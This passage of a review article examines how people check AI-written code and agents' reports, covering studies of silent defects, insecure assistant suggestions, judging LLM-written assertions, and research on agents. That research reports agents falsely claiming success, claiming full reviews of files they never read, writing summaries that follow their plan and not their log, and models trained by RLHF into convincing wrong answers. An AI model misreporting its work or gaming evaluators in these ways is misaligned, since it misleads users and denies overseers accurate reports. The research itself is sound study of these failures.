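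The interviews suggest why so many checks stayed generic. One participant assumed the code was correct once the tests passed. Another mostly copied the instructions into the chat and asked the agent to handle edge cases. A third had the agent write tests and then ran them. But a participant who corrected the Tags defect had noticed that the supplied example contained no mixed-case tags, so they tried some.

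An agent can write useful tests, but passing its own tests is weak evidence that its code is correct. *FeatureArc* (2026) is a benchmark in which coding agents add features to a program in stages, with hidden tests run on each stage. The code passed the hidden tests only 54.9% of the time when the agents' own checks covered every stated requirement, and 42.1% when they covered only some. A check can test a requirement without trying the one case that fails, as with the overlapping classes. The agents introduced these errors themselves, so silent defects don't occur only in studies that plant them.

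### Confidence, effort and time

Dissanayake and colleagues measured perceived oversight by asking participants after each task to rate, from 1 to 5, how confident they were that the code met every requirement and how thoroughly they had checked it.

Participants' confidence was a poor guide to whether they had corrected the defect. They rated their confidence 4 or 5 in 34 of the 43 cases (79%) where the defect remained. Average confidence was only slightly higher when they had corrected it (4.30 against 4.12 in the first round, and 4.22 against 3.94 in the second). Confidence also hardly followed task difficulty. It was higher on the Conflicts task, where 11 of 12 people handed over faulty code, than on the Tags task, where half fixed the defect.

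Thoroughness ratings were more informative, but only when comparing the same person's ratings on different tasks. Sixteen participants corrected one silent defect and left the other. On average, they rated themselves 0.93 points more thorough on the task where they corrected the defect. Ten rated that task higher, four rated both the same, and one rated it lower; the remaining participant is not accounted for. Between participants, higher ratings did not reliably go with more checking. Participants also gave the ratings after finishing the task, so finding and fixing a bug may itself have made them feel more thorough.

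Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on silent-defect tasks where they corrected the defect and 5.8 minutes where they didn't. Some of the extra time came after they found the defect, when they repaired the code and tested it again, so the difference doesn't show that people should take longer. More time is also not enough by itself, since participants spent an average of 8.7 minutes on Conflicts and 6.1 on Billing but corrected far more of the Billing defects.

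People who corrected a defect spent 62% of the task not typing, compared with 43% for people who didn't correct one. They may have used that time to read the code or think about what could go wrong. An interface that measured attention by counting keystrokes would have rated them as less engaged.

Participants also wore smart glasses and a sports watch, to test whether eye movements or bodily signals could show when someone had stopped checking properly. The pulse signal from the glasses was too noisy to use. The watch's heart and breathing measures did not differ reliably between the three conditions, or between defects that people corrected and those they left. Apparent differences in eye movements disappeared or reversed when the researchers compared each person's successes with their own failures. Averages over a whole task could hide a brief reaction, so these results don't rule out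 a useful signal, but they don't support using a watch to detect careless reviewing.

### After a visible failure

Overall, participants didn't check more carefully after the agent had obviously failed, although the researchers had expected them to. They corrected 14 of 36 silent defects (39%) that came before the visible failure in the same round, and 14 of 35 (40%) that came after it. The comparison is less clear because everyone had already seen a visible failure in the first round when they began the second.

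Timing appeared to matter more. Participants corrected the silent defect in 12 of 24 cases when it came immediately after the visible failure, but in only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. The difference was just statistically significant (p = 0.046), and it fits the intuitive explanation that a failure puts people on guard and a single success reassures them.

However, the second group had only six people. Each had two silent-defect tasks, one of them without a recorded outcome, so a few hurried or tired participants could explain the result. Dissanayake and colleagues call the finding suggestive for this reason.

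The numbers also have a gap. Twelve and one make 13 corrections, although the overall figure for silent defects after a visible failure implies 14. The published details suggest that each task had a fixed place within its set, and if so, the counts for each order can be worked out:

| Order within each round | Tasks with the silent defect | Corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Silent defect first (two orders, 12 people) | Conflicts, Tags | 7 of 24 (29%) |
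| Correct, silent, visible (6 people) | Billing, Attendance | 7 of 12 (58%) |
| Visible, silent, correct (6 people) | Billing, Attendance | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| Correct, visible, silent (6 people) | Equipment, Waitlist | 8 of 12 (67%) |
| Visible, correct, silent (6 people) | Equipment, Waitlist | 1 of 11 (9%) |

This reconstruction places the missing correction among the defects that came immediately after a visible failure. That brings the number corrected there to 13 of 24, which fits the published significance tests better. More importantly, it allows comparisons on the same tasks. For Billing and Attendance, people corrected 5 of 12 defects immediately after a visible failure and 7 of 12 immediately after a correct task. The whole effect comes from Equipment and Waitlist, where one group of six did unusually well and another unusually badly. A visible failure may make people more alert,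 but the result was reversed in one of the two available comparisons.

### Better checking, or a suspicion of traps

The correction rate rose from 28% in the first round to 51% in the second. The two sets of tasks were about equally hard overall (14 of 36 corrected in one, 14 of 35 in the other), and the improvement remained significant after the researchers adjusted for the individual task. About nine in ten participants went beyond the required tests in each round, so checking did not become more common. More participants examined relevant risks in the second round, but this could be due to chance. The clearest improvement was in recognising the defect. Among participants who had revealing evidence, 11 of 15 understood it in the first round and 19 of 20 in the second.

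One explanation is that the feedback between rounds taught people how to check. They had learned that code could pass the required tests and still fail broader ones, so they looked for requirements those tests might have missed. They had also practiced using the interface on three tasks.

The feedback may also have made participants suspect that defects had been planted. One participant had been confident in all three solutions until the results showed that one had failed. They then thought "there might be a trap in the questions" and checked more thoroughly. Someone who expects a trap is also more likely to treat an odd result as a bug, which would explain why so few people misread the evidence in the second round. Everyone received the feedback, so the experiment can't separate the effect of feedback from that of practice, or the effect of learning from that of suspicion.

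A warning can help reviewers find more defects even without any teaching. In *Less is More*, Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues (2022) asked 150 software developers to review a code change with two planted security flaws. One wrote sensitive data into an error log, and the other protected passwords with an outdated algorithm. Of the 33 developers who received no special instructions, one found the first flaw and seven found the second. Of the 41 asked to look for security problems, 19 found the first and 25 found the second. Adding a checklist made no significant further difference.

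Dissanayake and colleagues publish no false-alarm rate for the tasks without a defect. If people had merely grown suspicious, rather than learned, they should also have begun to object to correct code. But even a false-alarm rate might not separate learning from suspicion. In *Phishing for the Truth*, an experiment in which 117 people sorted 50 emails, those who knew that the study was about phishing took longer and handled the phishing emails better. They had become better at telling phishing from real emails, not just readier to call an email fraudulent. Expecting traps can therefore make someone a better reviewer for as long as they expect them.

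How long people stay suspicious of an agent may depend on how common its errors seem. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) had students search for a rare letter among similar ones. Students missed the rare letter less often when the researchers added trials that contained it and gave feedback afterwards. A later experiment suggested that the benefit came from making the letter seem more common, not from the feedback alone. In the coding study, the agent's first version was wrong in two tasks out of three, so participants who became suspicious had much more reason to stay that way than a developer whose agent is usually right.

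The first-round figure is therefore the better guide to how people check before they have learned from experience to expect a hidden defect. In that round, participants corrected 10 of 36 defects (28%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 16% to 44%). Even then they had some warning, because the instructions stated that the tests were incomplete and half the participants had already seen the agent fail.

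## Developers looking for bugs and vulnerabilities in AI-written code

Programmers who work with AI-written code have to catch both ordinary bugs and vulnerabilities, which are flaws that let someone misuse a program. A bug such as a missing refund eventually shows up on somebody's bill, but a vulnerability may cause no trouble until an attacker finds it. Some researchers score programs that people have written with an assistant. Others give people a piece of code and ask whether it is right, or plant bad suggestions in an assistant's output while people work on an ordinary task.

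Of these study designs, only asking developers to judge given code directly measures how often they catch flaws. When developers write a program with an assistant, a flaw in the finished program may come from a suggestion they accepted or from code they wrote themselves, and a secure program may never have contained a flaw to catch. When researchers plant flawed suggestions, they know which flaws could be caught, but a developer can reject one without having read it.

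### A function that passes its tests

In *Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?*, Perry, Srivastava and colleagues (2022) asked for a Python function that opens a file only if it is in the folder `/safedir`. Their AI assistant often proposed a check like this:

```python
def open_safe(path):
    if not path.startswith("/safedir"):
        return None
    return open(path)
```

A programmer might test the function with two paths and see it correctly open `/safedir/notes.txt` and refuse `/etc/passwd`, which is outside the folder. But `/safedir/../etc/passwd` passes the check because it starts with `/safedir`, and the function then opens `/etc/passwd` because two dots in a path mean "go up one folder". A symbolic link, an entry in the folder that points to a file somewhere else, also gets past the check. A secure version first finds the file's real location and then checks that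 location.

The missing refund was easier to test for because the brief said to subtract refunds, so a tester could work out the correct total. Here the brief says what must not happen but doesn't list the ways it could happen, so the tester has to think of an input that no honest user would type.

Automatic checks also miss security flaws. *The Effect of Security-Focused Prompts on Reported Findings*, a 2026 paper on AI-generated web applications, cites the BaxBench benchmark, in which attackers could exploit roughly half of the AI-written server programs that worked correctly. *Security in the Age of AI Teammates* (2026), which examines agents' proposed changes to real software projects, warns that security errors can get past both tests and code-analysis tools without causing any immediate failure. AI reviewers miss many flaws too. In *Can Agentic Code Review Catch Vulnerabilities Before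 They Are Merged?* (2026), one security-focused reviewer found 126 of 265 known flaws.

### Writing code with an assistant

Perry and colleagues gave 33 people an assistant built on Codex, an early OpenAI coding model, and had 14 others work without one. Two-thirds of the participants were undergraduates. Everyone could search the web, and everyone knew that the tasks were about security, which gave them more reason to look for vulnerabilities than most programmers have. This table gives the share of each group whose solution was fully secure:

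| Task | Language | With assistant | Without |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encrypt and decrypt text | Python | 21% | 43% |
| Sign a message | Python | 3% | 21% |
| Open files only in one folder | Python | 12% | 29% |
| Add a record to a database | JavaScript | 36% | 50% |
| Write a number with commas | C | 21% | 14% |

The group with the assistant did worse on four of the five tasks. It did slightly better on the fifth, which was in C, but none of its seven secure solutions did everything the task asked.

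The evidence for an overall effect is weaker than the table suggests. Each person in the smaller group accounts for seven percentage points. When Perry and colleagues combined the tasks and adjusted for experience and security training, the assistant's effect was just short of significant at the usual 0.05 level (p = 0.056). In the adjusted analyses of individual tasks, none of the five showed a significant effect after correction for multiple tests.

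One of the unadjusted results is also uncertain. In the database task, 36% of people with the assistant left their code open to SQL injection, in which an attacker types database commands into a field meant for something like a name. For people without the assistant, the paper's text gives 7%, but its results table gives 21%. The published p-value of 0.041 matches the 7% figure. With 21%, the difference would not be significant.

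People with the assistant also rated their answers as more secure, on average, in all five tasks. On the encryption task, people who wrote insecure solutions with the assistant gave them an average security rating of 3.5, compared with 2.0 for the only two people who wrote insecure solutions without it. In the folder task, people with secure solutions trusted the assistant less, rating their trust at 1.5, compared with 4.0 for people with insecure solutions. Distrust may have made some people check more carefully, or people who knew about the problem may have trusted the assistant less because they noticed its mistakes.

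One participant, unsure about a detail of an encryption key, said, "I will test this later but I'll trust my AI for now." Another participant got a correct but insecure message-signing function from the assistant, fixed a missing import, wrote tests, and submitted the code when it passed.

### A smaller effect in C

Sandoval, Pearce and colleagues (2022), in *Lost at C*, found much less cause for concern. They asked 58 students to write 11 C functions for a shopping list. Half the students had an AI assistant, and all had two weeks and a set of basic tests. Three of the researchers read all the code together, without knowing which group had written it, and recorded every security weakness they found. They classed a weakness as severe if its type was on a standard list of the 25 most dangerous.

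The researchers mainly tested whether the assistant made security worse by more than 10%, the limit they set as tolerable. For functions that compiled, they could conclude that it did not (p = 0.04). For functions that also passed the tests, the result narrowly missed significance (p = 0.06), even though the assisted group averaged 22% fewer severe weaknesses per line.

Counting by line favours the assisted group, which wrote longer programs (281 lines on average, against 248). The same flaw counts for less in a longer function. Adding up the published counts for the 11 functions gives this picture:

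| Functions | Severe weaknesses without assistant | Severe weaknesses with assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Passed the basic tests | 196 in 92 functions (2.1 each) | 262 in 124 functions (2.1 each) |
| Compiled but failed the tests | 110 in 77 functions (1.4 each) | 181 in 102 functions (1.8 each) |

The paper's own totals differ somewhat from these sums, but by either count the functions that passed the tests were no safer than those that failed. Some kinds of function were both easier to get working and more prone to weaknesses, so passing the tests did not itself make the code less secure, but it gave no assurance about security. One student accepted a suggestion that turned a list item into text. It passed the basic tests, but a long enough item name would make it write past the end of the memory set aside for the text.

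Sandoval and colleagues also traced the flaws in the assisted group's code. The students had written 63% of them, and 36% came from the assistant's suggestions, some of which the students had edited. The assistant had supplied about a third of the code, so its lines were about as flawed as the students' own.

The researchers counted how often the assistant suggested one memory error to the 24 students whose final code contained it. For 17 of them, the error first appeared in a suggestion. The 24 students saw 230 suggestions containing the error and accepted 53. They did not necessarily catch the error in the other 177, because a new suggestion appeared whenever a student paused, and many would have disappeared as the student kept typing.

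### Why the two studies differ

The two studies' results conflict less than their main conclusions, which *Not All Agents Are Equal* (2026) describes as partly conflicting. Perry and colleagues also found no clear effect on security in their C task, and the differences they did find were in Python and JavaScript, which Sandoval and colleagues didn't test.

The tasks also tested different knowledge. Writing a secure folder check requires knowing that a path can be misleading. Perry and colleagues report that people who solved this task securely either knew that already or found it on the web, and suspect that people with an assistant searched less. An assistant can therefore make security worse by replacing a search that would have revealed the problem. In the shopping-list assignment, many of the weaknesses arose because students in both groups often forgot to check whether a memory address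 was empty.

The assistants also worked differently. Perry and colleagues' participants typed requests in a separate window and could copy a whole solution from it. Sandoval and colleagues' assistant completed code a few lines at a time where the student was typing, which may have left more of the design to the student.

Perry and colleagues tested for any difference in how many people wrote secure code, while Sandoval and colleagues tested whether an increase in weaknesses stayed below 10%. An assistant that increased weaknesses by 5% could show a difference in the first test and still stay below the limit in the second. Both studies also used Codex models from 2022, so their rates are weak evidence of how many flaws a programmer would encounter with a current assistant.

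### Judging whether a test is right

If people can't read all the code an AI writes, they could read something shorter that checks it, such as assertions. An assertion is a line that states what must be true of a function's result and raises an error if it isn't. Reading assertions helps only if people can tell good ones from bad ones. *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions* (Kaufman, Murali and colleagues, 2026) tested whether 86 Python programmers, about two-thirds of them professional developers, could do so.

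Each participant saw ten short functions, each with an assertion that a language model had written. The researchers told participants to assume that each function was correct and asked whether the assertion described it accurately. The researchers balanced correct and incorrect assertions across the experiment.

Participants recognised 49.0% of the incorrect assertions (the catch rate) and 73.9% of the correct ones, which gives a false-alarm rate of 26%. They did somewhat better than chance, since they objected to incorrect assertions almost twice as often as to correct ones. Their confidence was about 4 on a scale from 0 to 5 whether they were right or wrong.

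The hardest case involved a function that returns the numbers two lists have in common, each listed once. The incorrect assertion was:

```python
assert ret == sorted([value for value in l1
    if value in l2 and ret.count(value) == 1])
```

Here `ret` is the function's result, and `l1` and `l2` are the two lists. If the lists are 1, 1, 2 and 1, 4, the function correctly returns a single 1. The assertion keeps both 1s from the first list and raises an error because they don't match the function's result. If the function had wrongly returned an empty list, the assertion would have passed, because it keeps only numbers that appear once in the result. Only 10% of people who saw this assertion recognised that it was wrong, whereas 92% of those who saw a correct assertion for the same function accepted it.

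The difficulty varied a great deal, and neither correct nor incorrect assertions were always easier to recognise. For a function that matches brackets, 82% of participants recognised the incorrect assertion and only 18% recognised the correct one. Few people judged each assertion, so these percentages are rough.

Kaufman and colleagues then had ten other people think aloud as they judged assertions for five of the functions. They did well when they could compare the description with the assertion clause by clause and see that something was missing, such as a check that the inputs were whole numbers. The assertion about common numbers has no missing clause, so someone has to try a list with a repeated number to find the problem.

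In 18 of the 29 cases where participants thought an assertion was wrong, they worked through an example that would make it fail. But in 14 of those, they already suspected a problem and used the example to confirm it. A reader who finds an assertion plausible has no particular reason to look for an input that breaks it. Similarly, in Dissanayake and colleagues' study, people usually understood a revealing test but often didn't think of running one.

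Some assertions came with a plain-English comment, but even accurate comments did not significantly improve people's judgements. When the comment left out part of what the assertion required, accuracy was 54%, compared with 63% with no comment. The difference between incomplete and accurate comments was significant. Incomplete comments also made people more confident than no comment did (4.25 against 3.99). In Microsoft's controlled trace study, too, people became surer of wrong answers when they had more explanation to read.

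People spent an average of 123 seconds on the incorrect assertions they caught and 97 seconds on those they accepted. The extra time could be why they caught the errors, or they could have spent it confirming suspicions they already had.

### Bad suggestions during ordinary work

The people in that experiment knew their job was to judge, but *To Tab or Not to Tab* (Hutchison, Patel and colleagues, 2026) studied students who had not been asked to. The researchers built a code-completion tool that suggests one line at a time and occasionally offers a deliberately bad one, such as a line that counts down when the student needs to count up. The 55 students in the analysis were taking a second programming course and had an hour to solve one problem in Java. They did not know that some suggestions were deliberately bad.

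A student failed one of these attention checks by accepting the bad line without immediately changing it. Students who accepted a larger share of all suggestions with the Tab key also failed a larger share of the checks, a strong rank correlation (0.73 out of a maximum of 1). Students who looked at suggestions for longer failed fewer checks, but this correlation was weak (−0.26) and could be due to chance.

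The strong correlation could arise even if frequent Tab users were no less careful than other students. If nobody read the suggestions, a student who accepted 80% of them would fail about 80% of the checks, and one who accepted 20% would fail about 20%. The second student's lower failure rate wouldn't show any ability to recognise bad lines. A better measure would compare how often each student accepts bad lines with how often they accept good ones. Hutchison and colleagues don't publish that comparison or an average failure rate.

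The scoring also counts only whether a student accepted a bad line, not whether they later fixed it. Students ignored about half of all suggestions, and a student who ignored a bad line passed the check even if they never read it. A student who accepted the line, ran the program, saw a wrong total and fixed it still failed. Students who ran their code more often tended to fail more checks, which may mean that some of them accepted lines quickly and relied on tests to find the mistakes. That works for a counter that goes the wrong way, but it would not work for the folder check, which gives the right result on every ordinary path.

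*Poisoned ChatGPT Finds Work for Idle Hands* (2023) reports a study in which developers did programming tasks, some with tools whose suggestions contained planted vulnerabilities, such as insecure encryption settings. Developers whose tool generated whole pieces of code were more likely to end up with insecure programs than those whose tool completed code as they typed or those with no tool. This is consistent with the idea that the type of assistant partly explains why Perry and colleagues' results differ from Sandoval and colleagues'. But the developers without a tool saw no planted flaws, so the comparison with them mainly reflects exposure to those flaws.

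### The work of checking

Reviewers may check less as they tire. Kaufman and colleagues limited their experiment to ten assertions per person because pilot participants began to lose attention after that.

In *When Help Hurts*, Fan, Liu and colleagues (2026) tried to measure this burden. Sixty participants did three Python tasks. The researchers compared working without AI to three ways of using the same model: suggestions in the code, a chat window, and a structured form for requests. According to CHI 2026 map's review of the paper, on a site about the conference where it appeared, people with AI finished faster, produced more correct code and reported a lower workload. But their stress and fatigue rose from one task to the next, and what the researchers call verification load accounted for part of the rise.

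Verification load is an index that combines failed runs, the time until the code first compiles, the amount of rewriting, pauses, and switches between activities. It does not measure whether people caught anything. Someone who immediately accepts an insecure function will have a low score, while a pause may be time spent reading carefully. In Dissanayake and colleagues' study, the people who corrected a defect spent more of the task not typing. A design that reduces verification load could therefore make checking easier or lead people to check less, and only measuring the catch rate would show which happened.

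*Feeling Easier, Working Harder* (2026) seems to contradict Fan and colleagues' finding of a lower workload. Its participants had to understand existing code, and an AI assistant increased their workload whether the code was short or long. The comparison groups may explain the conflict. Without AI, Fan and colleagues' participants had to write the program themselves, so the assistant saved them a lot of work and added some checking. People who only have to understand existing code must still read it when they have an assistant, and must also compare the assistant's explanation with their own understanding.

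### What expertise, test results and labels change

The evidence on expertise is mixed. Dissanayake and colleagues found that advanced programmers corrected silent defects far more often than beginners. In Perry and colleagues' combined analysis, people who had taken a security class wrote more secure code, and the estimated benefit of the class was about as large as the estimated harm from the assistant. In the database task, participants with security experience copied 7% of the assistant's outputs, while the others copied 25%. Yet Kaufman and colleagues found no sign that programming experience, Python skill or practice in writing assertions made people better judges.

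This may be because specific knowledge matters more than years of practice. Someone who has learned about SQL injection will recognise a query that inserts a user's text directly and know which input to try. There is no comparable lesson for the assertion about common numbers, so the reader has to work out unfamiliar logic. The study may also have been too small to detect a modest benefit of experience.

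Dissanayake and colleagues report that participants readily identified faulty code when it failed automatic checks. In *LLM-Based Test-Driven Interactive Code Generation* (2024), people reported less mental demand and effort when an assistant used tests to help them choose among its suggestions. But none of these results suggests that seeing code pass its tests makes people better at finding vulnerabilities.

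*Where AI Use Is Normalized, Author Seniority but Not AI Disclosure Biases Code Review* (2026) found that the stated rank of a code's author affected reviewers' ratings of the code, but a label saying that the author had used AI did not. Each participant received four pieces of code, three of them with planted bugs. The researchers randomly varied whether the page included the AI label and whether it gave the author's rank as junior or senior.

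The label might still have changed how many bugs people found, which ratings don't measure. It might also matter more in a workplace where AI-written code is unusual. But a label doesn't indicate what could be wrong, whereas the instruction that helped reviewers in Braz and colleagues' experiment specified what kind of error to look for.

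## The errors people tend to miss: false claims of success and plausible wrong results

Most of the flaws reviewers missed in AI-written code were in programs that looked finished and ran normally. Agents that issue refunds, collect prices or review documents make mistakes that are just as hard to see, for two reasons.

These errors are easy to miss for two reasons. First, the agent reports on its own work. If it tells a customer that a refund is on its way but never submits it, the customer reads the same message they would have read if the agent had submitted it. Second, a wrong result often has the same form as a right one. A saving of $195 looks as plausible as a saving of $265, and the billing function that ignored refunds returned an ordinary total. To catch such an error, the user needs something to compare the result with.

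An agent can describe its work truthfully and still deliver a wrong number, or falsely claim to have tested code that happens to be correct. Three papers from 2026 measured how often agents' reports are false or incomplete, but none had people read the reports. Their figures therefore show how many false claims users could encounter, but not how many they would catch.

### Claims of success that the database contradicts

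False success is an agent's claim to have completed a task when the state of the system contradicts it. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) gives the example of an airline agent that tells a customer it has updated a reservation and refunded $686, although the database has no record of this.

Advani looked for such claims in 9,876 recorded runs of tau2-bench, a benchmark in which agents handle requests from simulated customers of an airline, a shop and a telecoms company. A program scores each run by comparing the final state of the system with the correct one, so the score doesn't depend on what the agent wrote. Advani sorted the 1,730 failures by searching the agents' closing messages for phrases that claim completion, such as "successfully", or admit failure, such as "unable". By this method, 616 failures (36%) were false successes and 753 (44%) were honest failures.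 The rest had both kinds of phrase or neither. Human labels for 200 of the clear cases agreed with the sorting 91.5% of the time.

The share of failures that the model falsely claimed were successes ranged from 13% for GPT-5.2 to 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking-Preview. The Qwen model reasons at length before it answers, but it tended to use that reasoning to argue that the action should have worked instead of checking whether it had.

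These percentages cover only failed runs, and a customer doesn't know which runs failed. If all 8,146 successful runs also ended with a claim of success, about 7% of the claims were false (616 of 8,762). The figure is 11% to 12% for the airline and the shop, but only 0.4% for the telecoms company, where the simulated customer could independently check the state of the system. Such checks may discourage false claims, but Advani had only one set of tasks that allowed them, and those tasks may also differ in other ways.

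In the second benchmark, AppWorld, agents use simulated apps for email, payments, shopping and music. Some of these agents finish by writing either "success" or "fail" to a database, so nobody has to interpret their wording. Of 1,879 failed runs that ended with such a verdict, the agent wrote "success" in 1,425 (75.8%). The rate ranged from 67% for LLaMA-3 to 89% for DeepSeekCoder.

The 75.8% does not apply to failed runs in general. Advani left out two of the four agent designs because they write "success" whenever they finish, whatever the outcome. The figure also excludes 3,120 runs in which the agent stopped without giving a verdict. The AppWorld runs used much older models than the tau2-bench runs.

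### Why AI judges missed the false claims

A company that can't have people read every run may ask another language model to judge whether the agent succeeded. Advani tested five judge models with five different prompts on a sample of tau2-bench runs. The measure was AUROC, the chance that a judge gives a randomly chosen false success a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen real success. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and the best judge reached 0.64. Giving the judges the full specification of the correct result didn't improve on this.

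Advani's explanation is that the judges took confident closing language as evidence of completion. This is probably part of the reason but can't be all of it, because removing the closing message from the record raised no judge's score by more than 0.08.

The judges' best score on AppWorld was 0.54, but this low score doesn't show that they judge completion poorly. The test was to distinguish runs where the agent falsely claimed success from runs where it admitted failure, and the judges saw only the agent's actions, not its claim. Since both kinds of run had failed, a perfect judge of completion would have rated them all as failures and scored about 0.5.

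The tau2-bench records did contain usable clues. A simple statistical classifier, trained on the words in the runs, found 72% of the false successes when it flagged the most suspicious 10% of runs. The best AI judge found 13%. But half of the classifier's flags were false alarms, and it did much worse when Advani trained it on airline tasks and tested it on shop tasks, or the reverse. The judges' scores also don't predict how well people would do, since a customer can open their account and look for the refund.

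### Reviews that leave files unread

Reading a file changes nothing in the system, so a user checking whether an agent read it has nothing like the missing refund to look for. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, measured false claims about this kind of work. They gave 12 models five review tasks, such as auditing the security of a billing service or checking a collection of mathematical proofs. Each model could take in all the files for a task at once. The instructions asked the agent to report how it had scoped its review.

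Smyth and colleagues counted a file as covered if even one line found only in that file had appeared in the output of the agent's tools. By this lenient standard, agents still left at least one file unread in 774 of 1,140 runs (67.9%). In 53% of these incomplete reviews, the agent falsely claimed to have covered everything. In 28% it didn't mention the gap, and in 20% it admitted it. The researchers class the first two groups as misleading. Together they made up 80% of incomplete reviews overall, ranging from 59% for Claude Opus 5 to 96% for GPT-5.6-luna.

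The researchers had also planted defects in the files, so they could check what the gaps cost:

| Coverage and report | Planted defects the agent didn't report |
|---|---|
| Opened every file | 342 of 1,055 (32%) |
| Left files unread, claimed a complete review | 720 of 1,237 (58%) |
| Left files unread, didn't mention it | 273 of 650 (42%) |
| Left files unread, admitted it | 367 of 478 (77%) |

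The reviews honestly labeled as partial missed the most defects, partly because many of these reviews came from the proof task, where the defects were harder to find. But a user who reads that a review is partial knows there is more to check, and gets no such warning from a review labeled as complete.

Even the agents that opened every file missed about a third of the defects, so a true claim of full coverage doesn't mean that the findings are complete. In 18% of the runs in which the agent opened every file, it saw less than half of the lines. Agents reported 83% of the defects when the tools' output included every line needed to identify them, and 2% when any of those lines were missing.

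Delegating work to subagents, helper agents that each take part of the work, didn't solve the problem. In another 1,200 runs with six of the models, Smyth and colleagues either required or prohibited subagents. Requiring them led to more complete reviews, but 83% to 100% of the remaining incomplete reviews were still misleading, depending on the model.

These rates come from demanding tasks. Smyth and colleagues made the collections of files large and spread out because simpler ones didn't reliably produce the behaviour. They developed the tasks mainly by testing them on Claude Opus, and they used a language model to classify what each report claimed. The study is good evidence that current agents make false claims about coverage, but it doesn't show how often they do so in ordinary code review.

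### What a final summary leaves out

*Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) examined records of 5,851 sessions in which developers used coding agents on their own projects. In the 5,115 sessions with both a usable final report and a log, the report mentioned an average of 9.4% of the agent's actions.

This figure mostly reflects how much shorter reports are than logs. The median session had 59 actions, and the median report made four claims. The method matches each claim to at most one action, so a four-claim report could cover only about 7% of a 59-action log, however accurate it was. Even a claim like "Updated the three configuration files" would count as one action. A good summary leaves out most actions anyway. The study doesn't measure whether reports leave out the actions that matter to a reviewer, such as a failed test or a deleted file.

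How much a report left out was also a poor indicator of whether the developer would later change or remove the agent's code. In sessions where the developer did, reports omitted only about 1.6 percentage points more of the agent's actions than in other sessions.

More worryingly, the further an agent departed from its stated plan, the more the sequence of actions implied by its report resembled the plan rather than the log (rank correlation 0.55). When an agent had followed its plan, the report usually matched the log at least as well as it matched the plan. A user who approved the plan could therefore take a matching report as confirmation that the agent followed it. The measure is coarse, because it sorts all actions into six types and most reports contain only a few claims.

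Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich also tried to measure how many claims were true. Simple rules, such as matching a file name to the log, settled about 45% of the claims, and a language model judged most of the others. The researchers then checked 99 of the model's verdicts by hand, and this validation failed. The model found support in the log for 66 of the claims, while the human coder found it for 36. They agreed on only 56% of the claims, and Cohen's kappa was 0.185 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). The researchers therefore draw no conclusions from the model's estimate that 35% of claims were unsupported, but they think the true share is higher because the model accepted too many claims.

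The unsupported claims included "All tests pass" in a session where the agent had only searched the text of the test files and never run them. In another session, the agent reported creating a pull request (a proposal to merge code into a project), but the log had no command that would create one. Anyone who read these logs closely could have found the problem, but the study doesn't show whether the developers did.

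### What users say they found later

*Babysitting AI Agents* describes some of the false reports that users do discover. The study collected 163,487 posts, mostly about coding, written in eight Reddit communities between January 2025 and June 2026. A language model picked out 6,623 accounts of an agent handling a task in a way the user hadn't expected and sorted them into 23 categories. In 679 of them (10.3%), the agent had misreported its own actions, which the paper calls execution misrepresentation. One user learned only later that the agent had not properly updated one of 15 files. It had written the new function, but nothing in the program used it.

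Users can only post about failures they eventually noticed, and they are more likely to post about memorable ones. The 10.3% is therefore a share of complaints, not an estimate of how often agents misreport their work or how often people miss it. Only 0.8% of complaints described an agent citing something that didn't support its claim. Such citations may be rare, or users may seldom open them.

The researchers also surveyed 73 experienced users of agents. Each read short scenarios for five of the categories and rated how serious the failure was and how easy it would be to notice. Categories rated as more serious tended to be rated as less easy to notice (rank correlation −0.61), and execution misrepresentation was among those rated both serious and hard to notice. But these are opinions about written scenarios, from 14 to 17 people per category, and participants did not have to find a false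 report themselves.

People who said they had experienced a failure rated it easier to notice than people who said they hadn't but considered it plausible. Experience may teach users what to look for. Some people in the second group may also have experienced the failure without noticing it, which would support their view that it is hard to notice.

### Training that made wrong answers more convincing

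An older experiment did measure how well people catch errors, but in single answers and programs rather than in agents' work. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether a common training method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), makes a model's errors harder to catch. In RLHF, a reward model learns to predict which outputs people will approve of, and the language model is then trained to produce outputs that the reward model scores highly. If people approve of convincing wrong answers, the language model may learn to produce them.

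Thirty-five people judged answers to questions about long stories, with the story in front of them and three minutes per answer. Ten students judged programs, with ten minutes for each, and could write and run their own tests. Both groups judged outputs from before and after the training without knowing which was which.

After training, people approved more of the outputs, but the outputs were hardly more accurate. Wen and colleagues used two reward models on the story questions, one made for the task and one based on general preferences. With the first, the share of wrong answers that people caught fell from 59% to 35%. With the second, it fell from 53% to 30%. For programs, the share of wrong outputs that people caught fell by 18.3 percentage points.

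The reward used in training explains the result for programs. In a pilot, the students wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, so the researchers imitated them by rewarding any program that passed the two simplest tests available. Training then produced more programs that were partly wrong but passed all the students' tests.

*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, 2026) argues that faults in the training setup exaggerated the effect. It reports that the software cut the stories so short that GPT-4o judged 86% to 88% of the questions unanswerable from what remained. The reward model didn't receive the story. The language model therefore had little chance to learn to answer correctly, but it could still learn to sound convincing. The software also cut off about 30% to 35% of the programming problems.

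Chandna and colleagues then repeated the training on story questions with the general reward model, but they used a newer language model, had it reason before answering, and supplied the full stories. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas it hadn't improved in the original setup. They attribute the original pattern entirely to the missing text, but their follow-up test doesn't fully support this. When they removed the text again and kept their other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance, but the reward no longer rose at the expense of accuracy, so the newer model or the added reasoning must have mattered too. According to Chandna and colleagues, the original researchers replied that they had limited the information intentionally, since real evaluators often can't read everything either.

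The critique by Chandna and colleagues weakens the claim that normal RLHF makes models misleading, but it doesn't overturn the measurements of what people accepted, because they did not repeat the human part of the study. People caught fewer errors after a model had been rewarded for giving convincing answers when it had little means of getting them right. Smyth and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that similar pressure could lead agents to claim that they have done complete reviews, if whoever scores them during training sees only a convincing report.

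### What evidence would expose the error

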